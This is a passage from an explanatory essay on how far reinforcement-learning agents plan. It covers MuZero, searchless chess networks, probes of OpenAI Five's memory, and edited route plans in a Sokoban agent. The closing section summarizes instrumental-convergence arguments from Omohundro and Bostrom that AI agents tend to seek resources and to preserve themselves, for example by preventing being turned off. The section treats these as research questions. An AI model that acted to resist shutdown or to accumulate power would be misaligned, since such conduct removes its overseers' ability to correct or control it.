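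When Hamrick and colleagues limited the search tree to two steps during training, the agent still learned a reasonably good policy, even in Sokoban and Go. Two-step searches can teach long-range behaviour because the value estimates at the end of each search already reflect later events. Short training windows can teach it for the same reason.

Extra search also did not reliably help a finished agent. With 625 simulations, far more than in training, the median score dropped 4.7 percentage points below the baseline. Replacing the learned model with the real game improved the score by only about two points, so the model's errors were not the only cause. When Hamrick and colleagues switched to a breadth-first search, which tries moves whether or not the policy considers them likely, performance collapsed even with the real game as the model. In Sokoban, evaluating every action one step ahead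 was much worse than following the policy, apparently because the agent's value estimates were poor for positions it rarely entered. Chess networks seem to have less of this weakness, since AlphaZero and Leela both played better when they tried every legal move and compared the values.

Hamrick and colleagues tested whether search helps in unfamiliar situations by training agents on up to 100 mazes in a simplified Pac-Man and then giving them new ones. Search with the learned model helped very slightly up to 125 simulations, but scores fell sharply beyond that. Search with the real game as the model helped more, but the agents still scored far below what they would have achieved by training on the new mazes.

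### The learned model is best at familiar play

In *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and colleagues trained MuZero on Breakout and two simple control tasks, Cart Pole and Lunar Lander. They then gave its learned model sequences of actions and compared the total reward it predicted with the true total. The errors were close to zero over one or two steps but grew steadily as the sequences approached the five or ten steps used in training. The errors were also larger for sequences that MuZero was unlikely to choose.

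He and colleagues then tried a "free" search that ignored the policy and judged positions by random play inside the model. It failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. When the policy guided the search again, it outperformed the policy alone in the two control tasks, though by much less than a search using the real environment did. In Breakout it never beat the policy. These tests left out the value network to isolate the model, so they understate how much search helps the complete MuZero, which outperformed its policy in all three tasks.

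In AlphaZero, the policy mainly saves time by steering the search away from bad moves. He et al. conclude that in MuZero it also keeps the search where the model is accurate, which makes MuZero better at refining what it already does than at discovering a completely different course of action. They speculate that the model may help mainly by giving the network a more powerful way to compute values and policies, rather than by simulating the future accurately. MuZero's results in Go fit this idea, because it slightly exceeded AlphaZero's strength while using a smaller network to evaluate each position in the search tree.

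The model may still track the game closely in some settings. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) decoded hidden states into Go boards. The decoded boards were clear, with misplaced stones only in one kind of repeated capture and only at some training settings. But the MuZero versions the paper tested were also trained to reconstruct observations, unlike the original.

### Strong chess without search

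Ruoss and colleagues also tested how well a network could play if it was not designed to search. They took 10 million human games, had Stockfish evaluate each legal move in every position for 50 milliseconds, and trained a 270-million-parameter transformer to predict the 15 billion resulting evaluations. The transformer plays by estimating the value of each legal move and choosing the move with the highest value.

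This network earned a blitz (fast chess) rating of 2,895 against people on the website Lichess, within the grandmaster range there. Against other programs, it reached only 2,299, while Stockfish reached 2,713 with the same 50 milliseconds per move used to produce the training data. Ruoss and colleagues suggest several reasons for the gap between the network's two ratings. The two groups' ratings may not be comparable, programs may punish occasional tactical mistakes more severely, and people tend to resign lost games while programs play on.

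The chess network that Ruoss and colleagues trained to play without search was bad at finishing games. When several moves all led to a certain win, it gave them all the top value, so a mate in three scored the same as a mate in five. It might start on one winning line and switch to another at the next move, sometimes for long enough to draw or even lose. An agent that doesn't store its strategy can follow a long one only if its values distinguish progress from delay, which this network's values didn't do in these positions. Ruoss and colleagues fixed the problem by consulting Stockfish whenever the top five moves all had a predicted winning chance above 99 percent, so the playing system still used some search.

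Networks have improved since then. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained a 191-million-parameter network on games that Leela Chess Zero had played against itself with search. On a scale that puts Ruoss and colleagues' largest network at 2,299, it reached 2,374 by playing its policy's top move and 2,466 by comparing the values of all legal moves. The policy version needed about a fiftieth of the computation. The same network also made the full Leela engine, which uses search, more than 100 points stronger than an older network did. Versions with search beat Stockfish in several computer tournaments, and the best engines still search.

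*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that Leela's network, without search, won all five games against a player rated above 2,100. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) think the word "grandmaster" in that title goes beyond the evidence. Apart from those five games, the results against people come from online blitz, where ratings are well above those in over-the-board chess. Nobody has tested these networks in slow games, which give a human opponent time to calculate.

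Miłosz and colleagues also measured how the same network's accuracy falls as a forced checkmate becomes more distant.

| Moves to checkmate | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positions solved without search | 99.9% | 98.8% | 92.6% | 77.2% | 58.0% |

Part of this decline comes from the scoring, because a longer mate gives the network more chances to go wrong. A rough correction is to divide each figure by the one before it, which assumes that a correct first move in a mate in five leads to a typical mate in four. The estimated chance of a correct first move then falls from 99 percent for mates in two to 94, 83 and 75 percent for mates in three, four and five. The network often finds the first move of a nine-ply win, but it is less reliable on longer wins than on shorter ones.

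Miłosz and colleagues tried to improve the model through self-play without search. Its accuracy on mates in four rose from 77 to 81 percent, but its overall strength rose by at most about 17 points. A version trained only on puzzles solved more puzzles than any other version, but its strength in real play fell by about 260 points. Finding short forced wins is evidently only a small part of playing a whole game well.

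### Planner or policy?

In Go and chess, searching before each move is much better than relying on the policy alone, because the search can find a reply that the network's first assessment missed and change the decision, as in the pawn example. In most Atari games, searching before each move helps little once training has finished.

AlphaZero and MuZero differ less from OpenAI Five in long-range strategy. AlphaZero's search covers a small part of the game, and MuZero's search in Atari covers at most a few seconds, so neither can search from an opening decision to the final result. Like OpenAI Five, they depend on a value function trained to estimate which situations tend to end well. Any strategy spanning a whole game would have to come mainly from the network.

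All the searchless chess networks described here learned from the output of a search engine, so their strength doesn't show that model-free training works as well as training with search. OpenAI Five and AlphaStar trained without a search engine's output, although AlphaStar did use human games. Removing most or all of the search from MuZero's training made the results much worse, both in Ms. Pacman and across Hamrick and colleagues' eight tasks. A policy can learn much of what a search finds, but the search has to be run first unless the policy can learn the same things another way. A network that plays without search may also still plan internally, and some of Leela's networks show evidence of computing future moves.

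## How far ahead did OpenAI Five plan?

OpenAI Five's memory held enough information to predict some of its attacks 30 to 90 seconds before they happened. This information may not have been a plan, and the method used to find it was poorly suited to detecting longer plans. The agent's style of play doesn't show how far ahead it planned either, partly because separate programs made several of the longest-range decisions in its games.

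### Reading the memory

Each hero ran its own copy of the network, with its own LSTM memory. In *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019) reasoned that any plan should show up in this memory, because it was one of the few parts of the agent that could keep its actions consistent over long periods. They trained small separate networks, called hidden state decoders, to predict future events from the memory. For example, the decoders predicted whether the hero would help destroy a particular enemy building, reach a part of the map, kill an enemy or die, and whether its team would lose a building to the other team.

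Berner and colleagues blocked the building decoders' training signals from reaching the rest of the network, so the decoders had no influence on how the agent played. Any information the decoders found was therefore in the network because it helped the agent choose actions or estimate values, or because it was already in the observations.

The correct output for a decoder was γᵀ when the event was T steps away, so it was 1 just before the event and smaller by a factor of γ for each earlier step. Raiman and colleagues set γ to 1 − 1/900, which gives a discount horizon of 900 steps, or two minutes. This γ was separate from the agent's own discount factor.

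When the event came after the end of a 34-second training segment, the decoder bootstrapped its label from its own prediction at the end of the segment, as the value function did. Suppose a tower will fall in 60 seconds and the current segment has 30 seconds left. If the decoder outputs 0.78 at the end of the segment, the label now is 0.78 discounted over 30 seconds, or 0.61, which is the correct value for an event 60 seconds away.

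Raiman and colleagues tested decoders for successive versions of the agent on 1,000 self-play games. They used a threshold to turn each output into a yes or no, then measured recall (the share of real events that the decoder predicted) and the F1 score, which also penalises false alarms. Predictions of the team's own attacks were most accurate at about version 10,000 of 56,000, while predictions of enemy attacks improved until the end of training. The earliest correct predictions also came further ahead of the event in later versions.

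The early peak is weak evidence against the idea that a longer horizon produced longer plans, because these versions appear to come from Rerun, whose discount horizon doubled from three to six minutes only around version 23,000. But the opponents in self-play were improving too, and a better defence makes any attack harder to predict.

### Two attacks on the world champions

Raiman and colleagues also ran the decoders on the two games that OpenAI Five won against OG, the world champions, in April 2019. Their display drew a line from each hero to any building the decoders predicted the hero would attack within 60 seconds.

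In the first game, the lines pointed to the towers in the middle of the map. After 55 seconds, the team was about to destroy those towers, and the lines also pointed to towers inside the enemy base. The team attacked the base towers 29 seconds later.

In the second game, the decoders predicted an attack on a tower at the top of the map. Twenty-seven seconds later, the heroes had reached it, and the decoders predicted an attack on another tower, on the left side of the enemy base. After another 36 seconds, an enemy hero arrived to defend that tower, and the decoders stopped predicting a continued attack.

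Berner and colleagues describe a similar collapse in the first game. As two heroes attacked a tower, the predictions that they would help destroy it rose. Human players then chased the heroes off, and the predictions fell to zero. Creeps, the small computer-controlled soldiers, destroyed the tower half a minute later. The decoder was still right, because it was predicting only whether these heroes would take part.

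From results like these, Raiman and colleagues concluded that OpenAI Five planned 30 to 90 seconds ahead. (Their abstract says "minutes".)

### Why 90 seconds is not an upper limit

The decoders' discount made distant events almost invisible, as the labels for an event that is certain to happen make clear.

| Time until the event | Label |
|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 0.78 |
| 60 seconds | 0.61 |
| 90 seconds | 0.47 |
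| 2 minutes | 0.37 |
| 5 minutes | 0.08 |
| 10 minutes | 0.007 |

Even if the memory contained a definite plan to destroy a tower in ten minutes, a perfect decoder would output 0.007, about the same as for a tower the team would never attack. The threshold shortens the range further. At 0.5, for example, no decoder could correctly report an event more than 83 seconds away, however certain the event was. The 90-second figure may therefore reflect the decoders' settings as much as the foresight of the agent, whose own discount horizon was 14 minutes.

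Each output also combines how likely an event is with how soon it would happen. A 50 percent chance of an attack in 30 seconds produces the same number as an attack that is certain to come in 113 seconds, so Berner and colleagues warn against reading the outputs as calibrated probabilities.

One decoder with no discount predicted which team would win, and 18 minutes into the first game against OG it gave OpenAI Five a 95 percent chance. So the memory contained information about events much more than 90 seconds away. But OpenAI Five may have been able to judge that it was winning without having worked out how to win, as a chess player can.

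### Forecast or intention?

Some of the decoders' predictions were plainly of events the agent did not intend. The decoders predicted the enemy's attacks as well as the team's own. Although the agent presumably did not intend to die, the death prediction rose in one sequence as enemies closed in on a hero, who then narrowly escaped.

The attack predictions could be forecasts too, because the value function is computed from the same LSTM state. Destroying a tower earned a reward, so estimating value required some estimate of whether a tower was about to fall, even if the network chose each action without any plan. Five heroes walking towards a weakly defended tower are also a strong clue that they will attack it. Raiman and colleagues did not report how well a decoder could predict attacks from the current observation alone, so it is hard to say how much the memory added.

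A plan has to influence what the agent does. Researchers could test for this by changing the memory to indicate a different tower and seeing whether the heroes go there, and similar interventions have since been tried on other game-playing networks. Raiman and colleagues only read the memory. Their study is good evidence that it held information about the agent's future actions, but does not prove that the agent planned 30 to 90 seconds ahead.

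### Foresight and impatience in its play

In June 2018, OpenAI argued from the agents' behaviour that they used long-range strategy, citing mainly how they gave up gold to attack towers and control the map. The agents also repeatedly abandoned their safe lane, the path where a team can usually collect gold with the least risk, to take over the enemy's. Professional players had adopted this strategy only in the previous few years, and the commentator Blitz said it had taken him eight years of play to learn it.

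The rewards make the gold-for-towers trade weaker evidence of long-range planning. Under the final reward weights that Berner and colleagues list, destroying one of the outermost towers earned each of the five heroes 2.25, about as much as killing six creeps. Most of that reward came as the tower lost health, before it fell. An agent that looked only a minute or two ahead could have made the same choice.

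At one stage the agents grouped together too much, with all five heroes staying in a single lane and fighting whoever came. Berner and colleagues call this a local optimum, with more reward in the short term but less in the long term, because the team lost the resources in the other two lanes. They then assigned heroes to lanes at random during training and penalised them for leaving, although a later test suggested that this had made little difference. Moving as a group can therefore reflect either long-term or short-term planning, depending on what the team gives up to do it.

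The final agent concentrated resources in its strongest heroes, as human teams do, which is a form of investment. But it used abilities with long cooldowns (recharge times) more readily than people, who often save them for a better opportunity. It also used up items more quickly than people did. These habits can be sensible even if they look impatient, because saving an ability helps only if a much better opportunity comes soon enough. Otherwise the player gets fewer uses out of it.

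### Decisions the policy didn't make

The policy spent much of each game collecting gold, but a script determined what most of it bought, following a fixed list of lasting items for each hero. Other scripts determined which abilities a hero improved as it gained levels, which items it kept ready for use, and where the courier that delivers purchases went. Berner and colleagues think the agent could eventually have played better without the scripts, but it beat the best human players while still using them.

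A human player who saves for an expensive item has to judge whether it will still be useful once they can afford it. OpenAI Five's designers made that judgement in advance when they wrote its item lists, so saving for an expensive item is not evidence that the network planned ahead. The network did have to learn to play with the items it would get, which included some random variations on the lists during training.

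The opening draft, in which the teams take turns choosing heroes, also went to a separate program, and this one used search. OpenAI had added a win prediction to the network to see how the agent assessed its games, then realised that the prediction on the first frame would show how good a line-up was. The final version had 17 heroes, which allow 4,900,896 pairings of two five-hero teams. The program calculated the prediction for every pairing, then chose its heroes using *minimax*, working backwards from the last pick and assuming that each side would always choose the hero that was best for itself.

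Drafting could matter a great deal. At a public match in August 2018, OpenAI Five's predicted chance of winning was 95 percent after the draft for the first game and 76 percent after the draft for the second, and it won both (OpenAI, 2018). For the third game, the audience deliberately picked a bad line-up for OpenAI Five, whose predicted chance dropped to 2.9 percent, and it lost. In the first game against OG, the humans' first pick alone raised OpenAI Five's predicted chance from 52.8 to 65.1 percent.

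### The argument in 2018

After the August match, the writer gwern questioned OpenAI's claim that the system was optimising over a long horizon. In *OpenAI Five Benchmark*, gwern suspected that it focused too much on the early game, because its training method should make very long-range planning hard to learn. Another reader suggested that this focus might be the best way to play. Gwern agreed this was possible, but pointed out that many people thought the agents had lacked a coherent strategy later in the third game, though that game was a harsh test because of the bad line-up.

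Two losses to professional teams later that month were more informative. OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) reports that the agents kept a good chance of winning for the first 20 to 35 minutes of both games. They lost the first after 51 minutes to what OpenAI called "high-level strategic pushes", and the second after 45 minutes. This time, other people had chosen the line-ups. The agents also no longer had private, invulnerable couriers, which had kept them supplied with healing items and let them attack almost without pause. They had trained under the new rule for only six days, but OpenAI did not blame the change for the defeats.

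The Verge's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 defeat is still a win for artificial intelligence* (2018) describes agents that were extremely precise in fights but weak over spans of 10 or 20 minutes. In the second game, one human player quietly gathered resources while the other four kept the agents busy. The agents didn't seem to respond, and the hero he had built up helped destroy them at the end. Andrey Kurenkov, then a doctoral student at Stanford, thought the defeat showed that long-term thinking would need new systems. The games researcher Julian Togelius asked how anyone could tell long-term strategy from behaviour that only looks like it.

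The article also gives the agents a "reward half-life" of 14 minutes. Berner and colleagues report 14 minutes as the final discount horizon, so the article's figure may be a horizon mislabeled as a half-life. If so, the agents that lost in August 2018 already had the same horizon as the ones that later beat OG.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, rejected the idea that one strange habit revealed a general weakness. Critics had pointed to a hero that kept using its most powerful ability at the wrong time. In an interview for The Outline's *Researchers want to make an AI that can destroy human beings*, Brockman recalled a semi-professional player who beat an earlier one-against-one agent and blamed its losses on its odd behaviour. A week later, the agent was winning every game despite having the same odd habits.

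### What the 2019 results settled

OpenAI Five beat OG 2–0 on April 13, 2019. OpenAI (2019) credited the improvement since the previous August to eight times as much training computation, and reported that the new version won 99.9 percent of games against the old one. The win showed that Dota 2, at least with 17 heroes and a few banned items, required neither hierarchical methods nor the new systems Kurenkov had called for.

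The agents still favored short-term gains, as Brockman acknowledged according to The Verge's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 AI steamrolls world champion e-sports team with back-to-back victories* (2019). In the first game, they spent gold to revive dead heroes immediately, even early on, when people would normally save it. The purchases proved worthwhile. The policy had made this decision itself since December 2018, when OpenAI replaced the script for it. The agents' skill in fights was undisputed, and a team that wins enough fights may rarely need to out-plan its opponents.

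OpenAI then let the public play against the agents for four days. The agents won 99.4 percent of 7,257 games, or 99.0 percent excluding the 3,140 wins in which the human team quit early. WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* reports that learning was switched off, so people could repeat whatever had worked, and that two teams had winning streaks of between three and ten games. The agents evidently had weaknesses that 45,000 years of self-play had not removed. They may not have looked far enough ahead, or they may have faced an unfamiliar tactic that they would have learned to counter with more training.

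## Can a policy that does no search contain a plan?

A policy that does no search can contain a plan, at least in a small puzzle game. A model-free agent trained on Sokoban stores the routes it is about to take, and when researchers edited those routes, the agent usually followed the edited version. OpenAI Five's decoders only read its memory, so they couldn't show whether editing it would change the agent's play. A chess network from the Leela project also computes some of its future moves before it chooses the next one. The Sokoban and chess plans are short, and in both games the player sees the whole board.

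### What counts as planning

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) defines planning without requiring explicit search, because a model-free policy has none. It treats a plan as a sequence of possible future actions. Under this definition, an agent plans if it forms such sequences, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence its actions. It can predict the consequences with or without an explicit model.

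In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) distinguish having a plan from searching for one. They define search as generating several complete or partial plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the best. A network could instead hold a single plan and improve it by rules of thumb.

### Sokoban and the DRC agent

In Sokoban, the player walks around a grid and pushes boxes onto targets. The levels in these studies have an 8×8 playing area, four boxes and four targets. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable long before the mistake becomes obvious. In Bush and colleagues' version, the agent earns 1 for pushing a box onto a target and 10 for finishing the level. It loses 1 for pushing a box off a target and 0.01 for every step. A level ends after at most about 120 steps.

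In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained an agent for such puzzles that behaved in many ways like a planner. They gave its network, a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), no planning algorithm and relied on ordinary model-free training to produce one.

The network's memory has the same layout as the board, with a set of numbers for each square. In the version that later researchers studied most, three layers update this memory, and the stack of layers runs three times before each move. Each run is called a *tick*, so the network does nine rounds of computation per move. It carries its memory over from one move to the next.

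The agent solves more levels if it has to stand still for a few steps at the start. In Taufeeque and colleagues' replication, six such "thinking steps" raised the success rate by 4.7 percent. The board doesn't change during these steps, so the benefit must come from the extra computation. We would expect this from a planner, but a network that only needed time to pass information across the board might improve too.

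### Reading the routes

To find out what the network computes, Bush and colleagues trained *probes*, small classifiers that read a network's activations without changing them. They used the probes to try to predict, for each square of the board, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Each prediction had five possible values: up, down, left, right or never.

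The simplest probes took as input only the 32 numbers that one layer stores for the square in question. With 160 parameters, they were too small to compute a route, yet they predicted both directions far better than similar probes given the raw board. Adding the eight surrounding squares to the input improved the raw-board probes a lot but the network probes hardly at all. The network evidently stores the directions for each square at that square.

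The raw board is a weak baseline because no linear classifier could solve Sokoban from a small patch of the board. The comparison shows that the network relates each square to the rest of the level, but it could do this without planning.

Bush and colleagues also tested whether the agent stores a list of actions, such as "left, left, up". Probes predicting the action one to ten steps ahead did only slightly better when given the network's memory than when given the raw board. The stored plan is more like a map with arrows showing where the agent and the boxes will go, but not exactly when.

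### Plans that improve while the agent waits

Bush and colleagues then made the agent stand still for five steps, which gave it 15 extra ticks. Across 1,000 episodes, the routes that the probes read from its memory became steadily better predictions of what it later did. In some levels, a direct route was replaced by a longer one that avoided an obstacle. In others, two boxes swapped targets. Bush and colleagues interpret these changes as signs that the agent evaluates its plans, though they describe this part of their evidence as qualitative.

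The agent was tested on 200 levels designed to show whether it could forgo an immediate reward. One box stands beside a target at the entrance to a corridor, and another box and target are at the far end. Pushing the first box onto its target earns a point immediately but permanently blocks the corridor. The agent solved none of these levels without thinking time, but solved the vast majority when given enough of it.

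The agent often creates thinking time for itself. Taufeeque and colleagues found that it sometimes walks in a circle near the start of a level without touching a box, although every step reduces its reward. Forcing the agent to think for six steps removed about 75 percent of these early circles. When the team trained agents that could also stand still for a smaller penalty, they did so in place of many of the circles. *Pacing Outside the Box*, a post about the same research, reports that in other cases the agent starts with a greedy solution.

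Walking in circles is a small example of instrumental behaviour, but training may have reinforced it as a habit without the network representing what the delay is for.

### Editing the plan

The strongest evidence comes from experiments that changed the stored routes. Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long path, and 200 in which it could push one box to a target by a short or a long route. Without edits, the agent took the short option. They then edited its memory, adding the probe's pattern for "never" to the squares of the short route and an arrow to the first square of the long one. An edit counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level the long way.

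| Layer edited | Agent's path | Agent's path, random edit | Box's route | Box's route, random edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random edits had a similar strength but came from untrained probes. Their results varied between probes, with standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points, so the baselines are imprecise. The gap at layer 3 is still large for both kinds of route.

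The edit marked only the first square of the long route, and the network computed the rest. In the examples that Bush and colleagues show, the probes then decoded a complete new route from the network's memory. This would be hard to explain if the stored arrows were only a by-product of decisions made elsewhere in the network.

However, part of the success came from blocking the short route. The researchers repeated the "never" edits at every step, and success rates dropped when they left these edits out, especially for the agent's own path. A further experiment, in the corridor levels, doesn't have this weakness. Edits that marked the agent's future step into the corridor, or pointed the first box out of the way, let the agent solve levels that it otherwise failed without thinking time.

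Taufeeque and colleagues ran a harder test, using standard difficult levels instead of specially designed ones and trying to change the direction of a box's next push at arbitrary moments. This worked 49 percent of the time on average, or 83 percent if any of the three other directions counted as a success. Many of the failed edits would have pushed a box into an obvious dead end. Edits to the agent's own direction worked only 7 percent of the time, or 21 percent by the more generous count.

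A later study, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), helps to explain the low figures. The researchers examined all 96 channels of the network's memory, each of which holds one number per square, and identified 59 that carry planned routes. Editing the channels directly succeeded 86 percent of the time for boxes and 53 percent for the agent. The agent's score is kept down because the channels for its movement matter only when it isn't pushing a box. The earlier probes had also picked up channels that merely correlated with the plan.

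The same study tested whether the agent relies on its stored plan or works out a new one at every step. Before each step, the team erased what the 59 channels had kept from the previous step and let the network recompute them from the current board. The share of levels solved fell by 58 percent, compared with 11 percent when the team did the same to the other 37 channels. This agent depends heavily on memory, although an ideal policy could follow a long strategy without remembering it.

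### How the network builds a route

Bush and colleagues saw routes growing forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, often several at a time. They compared this to parallel bidirectional search, in which searches from opposite ends of a problem meet in the middle. AlphaZero and MuZero search only forward from the current position. Working from both ends suits this network because each tick can extend a route by only a few squares.

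Taufeeque and colleagues traced the process to particular weights in the network:

1. The first layers activate a few squares next to each box and each target.
2. Small sets of weights extend this activity one square at a time in the same direction. Weaker ones let a route turn a corner.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values. These spread back along a blocked route and erase its last steps, which lets an alternative emerge.
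4. Where two routes compete for the same box, each suppresses the other until the stronger one wins.

The weights in the second step act as part of a model of the game, because they encode where a move in each direction leads. Nobody programmed them, and training rewarded the agent only for its play. The team found the same kinds of weights in four other networks trained from different random starting points.

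### The plans reach past the discount horizon

Both groups trained their agents with γ = 0.97, which gives a discount horizon of 33 steps and a half-life of 23, and used training windows of 20 steps. In the network that Taufeeque and colleagues studied in 2024, a probe could predict at least 90 percent of box pushes 50 steps before they happened.

| Quantity | Steps |
|---|---|
| Training window | 20 |
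| Median solution of a training level | 30 |
| Discount horizon | 33 |
| Distance at which the probe predicted at least 90% of box pushes | 50 |

The stored routes therefore extended about 1.5 times as far as the discount horizon and 2.5 times as far as the training window. The evidence that the most distant parts influence play is less direct than the prediction figure, because in the 2024 experiments only the square where the box or the agent currently was was edited. Bush and colleagues edited squares further along a route, which changed what the agent did first, but they didn't measure how the effect depends on distance.

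Plans of this length are unsurprising given the rewards. With γ = 0.97, an event 50 steps away keeps 22 percent of its weight, so the bonus of 10 for finishing a level is worth 2.2, more than twice the immediate reward for placing a box. The bonus outweighs that reward until it is about 75 steps away, so an agent that ignored everything beyond its discount horizon would lose a lot of reward.

Taufeeque and colleagues also found no sign of discounting in the stored routes. If the activity along a route represented discounted reward, longer routes would have weaker activity, and they don't. The agent usually takes the shorter of two routes because the shorter one tends to connect a box to a target first. The team used this finding to make the agent choose the longer route.

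These plans have limits, but γ doesn't set them directly. In a test with zigzag corridors, a version of the 2024 network adapted to larger boards solved every level up to 15×15 but failed from 16×16 onwards, however long it waited. In the later study, researchers multiplied the route-extending weights by 1.4, and the agent solved a 40×40 level without retraining. An experiment that varied γ during training would be needed to find out whether a longer discount horizon also produces longer plans.

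### Look-ahead in a chess network

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) looked for representations of future moves in Leela's policy network, which they ran without its usual tree search. This network is a less pure example of a policy without search than the Sokoban agent, because it learned by imitating search results. But it's much larger, with 109 million parameters against 1.3 million, and its developers built it to win at chess rather than to study planning.

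In one example puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn captures it, and a white rook gives checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, information about h4 should affect its decision to move the knight. To test this, the researchers altered the board slightly so that the knight move was no longer good. They copied the network's activations for a single square from the altered board into its computation for the original board, then measured how much the probability of the correct move fell.

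In the middle layers, the square where the player's next move would land was unusually important. On average, replacing its activations at layer 10 was equivalent to cutting the correct move's probability from 50 to 13 percent. For the most influential unrelated square, the equivalent drop was from 50 to 37 percent.

The team also found a component that carries information back from the square of the later move to the square of the first. In over a tenth of the puzzles, setting a single number in this component to zero, out of about 1.5 million of the same type, lowered the equivalent probability from 50 to 18 percent or less. A probe predicted with 92 percent accuracy where the player's next move would land, compared with 15 percent for a probe on an untrained network.

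Jenner and colleagues chose positions where look-ahead was likely. From 900,000 puzzles, they kept about 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker network didn't. The results therefore don't measure how often Leela looks ahead in ordinary play. The effects were also weaker in puzzles where the opponent's reply landed on a different square from the first move. The two squares are the same when, for example, the first move sacrifices a piece and the opponent captures it.

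*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests to the fifth and seventh plies, which are the player's third and fourth moves. The fifth had a measurable effect in most types of puzzle. Probes could still detect the seventh, but with low accuracy, and Cruz puts it near the limit of the network's look-ahead. Jenner and colleagues had examined only one line of play. Cruz found that disrupting the squares of one winning line often made the network choose another, which is evidence that it also considers alternatives.

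A network can also compute a good line and then not play it. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* examines 8,648 puzzles in which one of Leela's intermediate layers favours the correct move but the final output differs. The signs of look-ahead were almost as clear as in puzzles that Leela solves. A probe could identify the player's next move with up to 79 percent accuracy, against 90 percent for solved puzzles. In 87 percent of the unsolved puzzles, the solution involved a sacrifice, and the last layers usually replaced it with a quieter move.

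When the researchers reduced the weight a late layer gave to the opponent's threats, Leela solved 72 percent of the puzzles it had previously got wrong in this way. A learned preference for safe moves had apparently overridden the calculation. Finding a plan in a network's activations is therefore not enough to predict what the network will do.

### Plans or rules of thumb?

The rival explanation is that these networks have learned a large collection of heuristics. A chess network could learn that a knight attacking two pieces at once is usually good, without working out what happens next. A Sokoban agent could learn which way to push a box from the shape of the nearby walls.

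Fixed rules of this sort wouldn't explain why extra time turns a blocked Sokoban route into a workable one, or why changing one arrow and closing the short route leads to a whole new route. The mechanism found by analyzing the weights accounts for both. But each part of that mechanism is a simple local rule, such as "continue in the same direction until you reach a wall", and the plan comes from applying these rules repeatedly. The two explanations are therefore partly compatible in this network.

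It's less clear how well the agent evaluates its plans. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues found no representation of how good each plan was, and concluded with low confidence that the agent didn't search by comparing values. The 2025 study found competition between routes, but the route that connects first usually wins. The agent can reject a route because a wall blocks it, which meets Bush and colleagues' requirement to predict consequences, but it doesn't seem to calculate each route's expected return and choose the route with the highest.

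The 2025 study nevertheless presents the agent as a *mesa-optimizer*, meaning a trained system that itself pursues goals through internal reasoning. The term fits if building a workable route to a target counts as pursuing a goal. This is a much weaker claim than saying that the agent has goals beyond the current puzzle.

Heuristics are harder to rule out in chess. Leela was trained on a vast number of positions and may have learned common combinations as single patterns, including where pieces land on later moves. Such patterns could produce many of the same results as step-by-step calculation. Cruz found that different parts of the network matter for different types of puzzle, which fits this idea. But the same component also helped with moves at several distances, which suggests a more general method. Jenner and colleagues say they can't yet describe the algorithm precisely.

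### From a puzzle board to a strategy game

Bush and colleagues checked whether their result depended on the DRC's unusual design. They found similar stored routes in a version with nine layers and only one tick per move, which is close to an ordinary recurrent network. They also found preliminary evidence in a ResNet, a common type of image-processing network with no memory, and in a DRC agent playing a small version of Pac-Man. But they write that whether "a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment remains unanswered".

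Sokoban is especially well suited to this kind of plan. The board is fully visible, nothing moves unless the agent moves it, and every action has a predictable result, so a route that works now will still work 50 steps later. The networks also process the board square by square, so they can store a route as the direction to move at each square, and researchers know where to look for it. In Dota 2 or StarCraft II, an opponent can ruin a detailed route within seconds, and the fog of war may prevent the agent from seeing why.

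The difference in length is also large. At OpenAI Five's pace, 50 steps take less than seven seconds, while its final discount horizon was 14 minutes. Seven plies are about a tenth of a typical chess game. A strategy-game agent that planned several minutes ahead would probably need to store units larger than single actions, such as "take this tower, then attack the base". The Sokoban and chess studies found only individual pushes, steps and moves, so they don't show whether model-free training can produce plans made of larger units.

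## Does a longer horizon make it worth acquiring resources and power?

A longer horizon makes an agent more willing to give up reward now for resources that bring more reward later, and it's easy to calculate the horizon at which it starts to invest this way. It's less clear whether a longer horizon makes power in general more worth acquiring. Theorems show that optimal agents tend to keep their options open, but the results about shutdown assume little or no discounting. A short horizon removes the incentive to invest, but some agents trained with one have still learned to do it.

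### The argument and its assumption about time

*Instrumental convergence* is the idea that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue many of the same intermediate ones. Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that advanced AI systems of any design will tend to protect themselves and acquire resources unless something counteracts these tendencies. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) uses the standard example of a chess-playing robot, which needs computing power and could use money to buy chess books and tutors. Omohundro (2016) adds in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* that a robot can't play chess once someone turns it off, so it should try to prevent that.

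Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the best-known statement of the thesis that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain things because they raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. These include self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged, better technology and more resources.

The argument depends on the agent caring about the future. Bostrom's case for self-preservation starts from a goal that "extends some way into the future", because an agent with nothing to gain later has no reason to preserve itself. Acquiring resources usually means giving something up now for a benefit later, and Bostrom notes that a very high discount rate could strongly discourage such investment.

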